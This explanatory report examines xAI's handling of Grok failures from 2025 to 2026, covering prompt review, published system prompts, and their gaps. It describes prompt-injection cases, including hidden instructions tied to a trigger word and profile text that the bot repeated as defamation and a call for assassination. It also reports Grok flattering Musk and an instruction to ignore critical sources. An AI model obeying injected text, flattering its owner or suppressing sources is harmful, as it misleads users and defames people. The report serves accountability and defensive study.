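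Grok's replies by themselves are poor evidence of anyone's intentions. In remarks quoted by eWeek, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, observed that Musk wants to control Grok, yet it criticizes him every day. Musk complained about its answers in June, so they did not reliably reflect his wishes. Gemini's images are also poor evidence of intent, because a rule that added diversity to every request would have produced the same pictures of the Founding Fathers whether its author disliked white people or had not considered historical subjects.

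Records from before each failure would be much better evidence, particularly messages requesting a change, reviewers' comments and any test results. Kim's lawsuit could reveal some of them if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Because the case is about his dismissal, a court might require xAI to produce his warnings and Ba's replies but not the history of the bot's prompts.

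## What happened after xAI published its prompts and changed its review rules

After Grok's failures in May and July 2025, xAI changed how it managed the bot's instructions. The changes are a partial test of the company's explanations for those failures. If an unreviewed edit was the whole cause of the May replies, a working review rule should prevent similar failures. A later failure with a different trigger would suggest that xAI had left other causes in place, even if it had identified the May trigger correctly.

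### The review rule and the monitoring team

In May, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where users could read and comment on them. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to monitor Grok constantly. The monitoring was meant to help xAI respond faster to problems its automated systems missed, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July, the company announced more monitoring and more checks before release.

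No xAI employee is publicly known to have changed Grok's prompt without approval since May 2025, after two such cases in four months. This is the best evidence that the review rule worked, but it is weak. Outsiders learned of the February edit because Grok's answers revealed it, and of the May edit because the replies were absurd. A subtler edit could have gone unnoticed. For example, xAI never explained why Grok's answers on the web changed in early November 2025.

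The July failure came less than two months after xAI promised new review rules. Those rules covered changes to prompts, but the July 7 update changed pipeline code. The July 6 prompt revision was deliberate, and a second reviewer cannot stop an edit that the company wants.

xAI's own account of the July posts implies that its new review rule did not cover the change that caused them. Neumann and colleagues attribute the posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the May replies. If that were right, someone would have had to bypass the new rule within weeks of its introduction.

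Despite the monitoring, xAI left the bot running for hours after staff had noticed the bad replies. A team working around the clock would have been on duty during the first night the faulty code ran. There may have been little abuse to see before morning, but that would not explain the delay after staff noticed it.

### What the published prompts included

xAI discloses more than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025 and found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their main models. Anthropic's disclosure was also incomplete, since it left out the descriptions of the tools that its models can use.

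Publishing the prompts had some practical value in July. xAI posted the "politically incorrect" line in its public repository about 31 hours before the faulty code update, so anyone could read it before Grok praised Hitler. Journalists and researchers could also test old prompts later. But publication could not prevent the posts, because readers who disliked the line had no power to remove it.

The repository did not include the instructions that xAI blamed for those posts. Willison noticed the omission and recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

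Automatic updates would keep the published files current, but they might not have exposed the July 7 instructions, because pipeline code added those separately. A program can load the published system prompt and add more instructions before sending everything to the model, so an accurate published file may still not show everything the model received.

| Text that reaches the model | What a published prompt file reveals |
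|---|---|
| System prompt | The wording, if the file is current |
| Date, user's name and other details filled in by code | The blanks, but not what goes into them |
| Instructions that code appends | Nothing, unless xAI publishes them as well |
| Posts in the thread and search results | Nothing |

xAI could close the gap by publishing the code that assembles the context, or the full contexts from sample requests with private details removed. The full contexts would show any appended instructions, even if the engineers had forgotten about the old code.

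The repository included some of the text that xAI adds to requests. The Future of Life Institute lists "injected prefix prompts" for Grok models accessed through the API. These prefixes make it somewhat more plausible that hidden instructions contributed to the gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast in the test of the ethnonationalist statement, since xAI may not have added the same prefix to both.

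Other live instructions seem to have been missing from the repository. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that, after the July incident, Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts for its personas, the characters users can choose to talk to. The personas included a therapist, a romantic anime character and one instructed to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world. The institute's November list of the repository's contents does not mention any persona prompts.

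### Why outsiders cannot easily check the files

Users can check the published file by asking the chatbot for its prompt and comparing the two. In July 2025 a user tried this with Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, and it refused. This seemed to contradict Babuschkin, who had written in a February post, which he later deleted, that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

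Willison, who recorded the exchange, then found two innocent explanations. The website may have failed to display a prompt that contained formatting code, or Grok 4 Heavy may have searched the web and found the published prompt for ordinary Grok 4. The second possibility weakens this check, because once a prompt is public, a model with a search tool can recite it even if its own instructions are different. A match therefore doesn't prove that the model is using the published prompt.

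Comparing Grok's answers over time avoids this difficulty. If Kröger and Barkett's test detected a change on a day when the published files stayed the same, something outside those files must have changed, though not necessarily an instruction.

Even a complete and current prompt would not guarantee good behavior. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* warns that a regulator who assessed only the wording could certify a developer's intentions rather than the model's behavior, because a model may not follow its instructions. A developer could also publish a respectable prompt while shaping the model through fine-tuning or hidden code.

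These are reasons to ask for more than the prompt, but publishing it is still useful. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that governments should consider requiring publication, mainly because of manipulation subtler than the South Africa replies. The February instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, for example, could have shaped many answers without making any of them look strange, but anyone reading the prompt would have recognized the problem immediately.

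xAI went further in July 2026, after users discovered that its programming tool, Grok Build, could upload whole folders from their computers to the company's servers. One user reported losing control of passwords and private photos in this way. xAI disabled the uploads, promised to delete the data and published the tool's entire code, about 845,000 lines. Readers could find the system prompt, the software around it and the disabled remnants of the upload feature.

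This was a much better disclosure than a prompt file, but xAI released the code as a single version without its history. Willison noted that this kept readers from seeing how the code had developed. He had also seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded so much. The code shows what the program can do, but a change history would have helped to show when engineers added the uploads and perhaps why.

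### What users want to know about system prompts

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts after showing them real examples from Anthropic and xAI. About 68% definitely wanted some form of transparency, another 21% wanted it in certain situations (such as when a chatbot gives medical or financial advice), and 11% wanted none.

Most participants wanted transparency even though they accepted arguments against it. About 73% considered security risks a valid objection to publishing prompts, 57% were concerned about misuse, and 40% about political groups exploiting the information. They apparently thought the benefits outweighed these risks, or that companies could disclose prompts in a way that limited the risks.

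Participants agreed less on what to disclose. The complete prompt was the most popular choice, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. About 60% wanted the information when they first used a system, and 55% wanted it when the system changed.

xAI's repository serves the first group reasonably well but does little for people who want a summary or a notice. Someone reading a public reply on X gets no sign that the bot's instructions changed that morning. A short message in the app, with a link to the old and new wording, would come closer to what the participants asked for.

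The survey is small, and its participants were mostly regular users of AI, 44% of them daily. They also answered just after being given an explanation of how much system prompts matter. The results show that people like the idea of disclosure, but they don't show how many would read a prompt or notice a troubling line in it.

About 79% also wanted some influence over the prompt, though only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions. Such influence would be hard to arrange for the @grok bot, because one user's settings would affect a reply that everyone else in the thread can read.

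### The state of the repository

xAI updated the published prompts several times in July 2025 and then less often. xAI's GitHub page from late October 2025 gives September 2 as the date of the last update. At that point 46 reported issues and 25 suggested changes from outsiders were still open.

The latest available record is SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page on a site that tracks software projects. It lists the last change as six months earlier and rates the maintainers' responsiveness as "inactive", although its summary calls the repository "actively updated". The repository had gained 569 stars from users since late October and was gaining 87 a month. At that rate, the page dates from about May 2026, which would put the last change in about November 2025.

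xAI kept releasing models after that. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that users have extracted or found, includes one for Grok 4.2, and xAI released another new model in July 2026. If the repository did not change in the meantime, the public was again learning about Grok's instructions from leaks, as it had before May 2025. xAI may have resumed its updates since then, but by about May 2026 it had very probably stopped keeping its promise to publish current prompts.

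Staff losses may be part of the reason. By May 2026, xAI had lost most of its founding team and at least 50 researchers and engineers, according to reports cited by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. A repository updated by hand is easy to neglect when the person who updates it leaves.

### Praise for Musk, November 2025

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It called him more brilliant than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus, according to InternetUA in 2026. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their requests to trick the bot.

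According to this explanation, the cause was users' messages, which xAI cannot control by publishing its prompts or reviewing employees' edits. That is plausible for some of the replies, since leading questions can get flattery out of most chatbots. But a request to compare two people is not a trick, and a sound model should be able to answer it without always choosing its owner.

Someone could tell the two possibilities apart by asking Grok the same questions about Musk and about another famous executive. If Grok praised both equally extravagantly, the wording of the questions would be the likely cause. If it praised only Musk that extravagantly, it would have a bias in his favor, from its training, its instructions or the material it had found in searches.

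The line xAI had added in July 2025 to stop Grok from adopting Musk's opinions did not address flattery. A model can follow it and still conclude from its own analysis that Musk is a genius.

### The posts of August 2026

On Tuesday, August 11, 2026, the @grok bot falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and posted a call for his assassination. According to an IBTimes UK story of August 15, users had apparently put these statements in their X profiles and asked the bot to repeat them. The bot posted the words under its own name, so a screenshot of the reply alone looked like Grok's opinion.

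The explanation that spread was a "prompt-injection glitch". In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its developer or user. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the phrase to Grok. InternetUA, relaying a Futurism report, also says the chatbot called the incident a prompt injection when users asked about it. Neither story attributes the explanation to xAI.

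As in May 2025, the bot's own explanation is weak evidence, and the label fits only loosely. Reportedly, the profiles contained statements for the bot to repeat, and the user openly told the bot to repeat them. "Glitch" is also misleading, because the software may have worked as designed. It supplied the profile text, and the model did as the user asked.

Security researchers had already warned xAI about related weaknesses. In December 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, which attackers could use to target particular people with hidden instructions. xAI closed his reports as "Informational". Two months later, Fabian Stelzer posted hidden instructions on X together with an invented word, and Grok followed them whenever a question included that word. Willison, who described both cases, called X one of the most hostile environments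 he could imagine when it came to such attacks.

xAI had also once used an instruction that might have helped. Its published prompt for the bot contained a line telling Grok never to "parrot" material from its context, which the company deleted on July 15, 2025, as Neumann and colleagues document. It is unknown whether the bot had a similar instruction in August 2026, or whether the model would have obeyed it over a direct request from a user.

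Keeping the prompt secret would not have prevented these posts, because users only needed to know that the bot could read their profiles. Publishing the prompt would not have helped either. More effective measures would be training the model to refuse such requests, labeling quoted text clearly in the reply, or checking the bot's output for threats and accusations before posting it.

### The bot as company spokesperson

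About a week later, a different fault gave some users of Grok's website long passages of meaningless text, in one case after a request for a PDF file. The Grok account on X called this a rare, temporary failure and wrote that all services were operating normally. InternetUA reported that xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment, but The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed the account's statement about services to xAI.

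Something similar had happened in May 2025, when some of the press treated Grok's explanation of its Holocaust answer as xAI's. xAI itself published its July 2025 apology through the Grok account, so readers have difficulty telling a statement that staff have investigated and approved from a reply that the model generated in seconds. xAI could solve this by publishing its incident reports only on its own account or website.

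### Outside demands for an explanation

Members of Congress appear to have made the most detailed public request for the causes of the July 2025 posts, but their letter did not ask about the July 6 revision or the July 7 code update. European rules could produce a little more information. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI commit to providing the system prompt in a report on each model. A company that interpreted "system prompt" narrowly could still leave out instructions that pipeline code adds.

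Courts may obtain more information, though on a different subject. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. Masnick and Bode write on the blog Techdirt that Musk first joined in by requesting a picture of himself in a bikini, then warned that people who misused Grok would face consequences. In a lawsuit reported on December 1, 2026, New Mexico alleges that staff warnings went unheeded. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) lists the defendants as Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX.

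If the allegation is true, xAI knew about the fault in that case. A rule for reviewing prompt edits cannot prevent harm that can occur without an edit, and monitoring helps only if managers act on what the monitors report.

### Which failures the reforms could have prevented

The table applies xAI's reforms to each Grok failure as if the company had carried them out fully beforehand.

| Failure | Likely effect of the reforms |
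|---|---|
| Instruction protecting Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Review could have stopped it, and publication would have exposed it |
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Review could have stopped the edit if nobody was able to bypass it |
| Prompt revision of July 6, 2025 | Publication exposed it, but review would not stop a change that xAI wanted |
| Instructions appended on July 7, 2025 | Release checks could have caught them if they covered pipeline code and included hostile threads |
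| Praise for Musk, November 2025 | Testing might have caught it, but reviewing edits would help only if an edit was the cause |
| Repeated profile text, August 2026 | Testing with hostile users could have caught it, but prompt review and publication could not |

The reforms fit the failures of February and May well, since in both cases one person changed an instruction without approval. No other such case is known, which supports xAI's account of how those two began. Preventing each of the later failures would have required something else, such as a test of the whole system or a model that would decline to repeat abuse. xAI announced additional checks in July 2025, but it has not published results showing whether they covered requests like those of August 2026.
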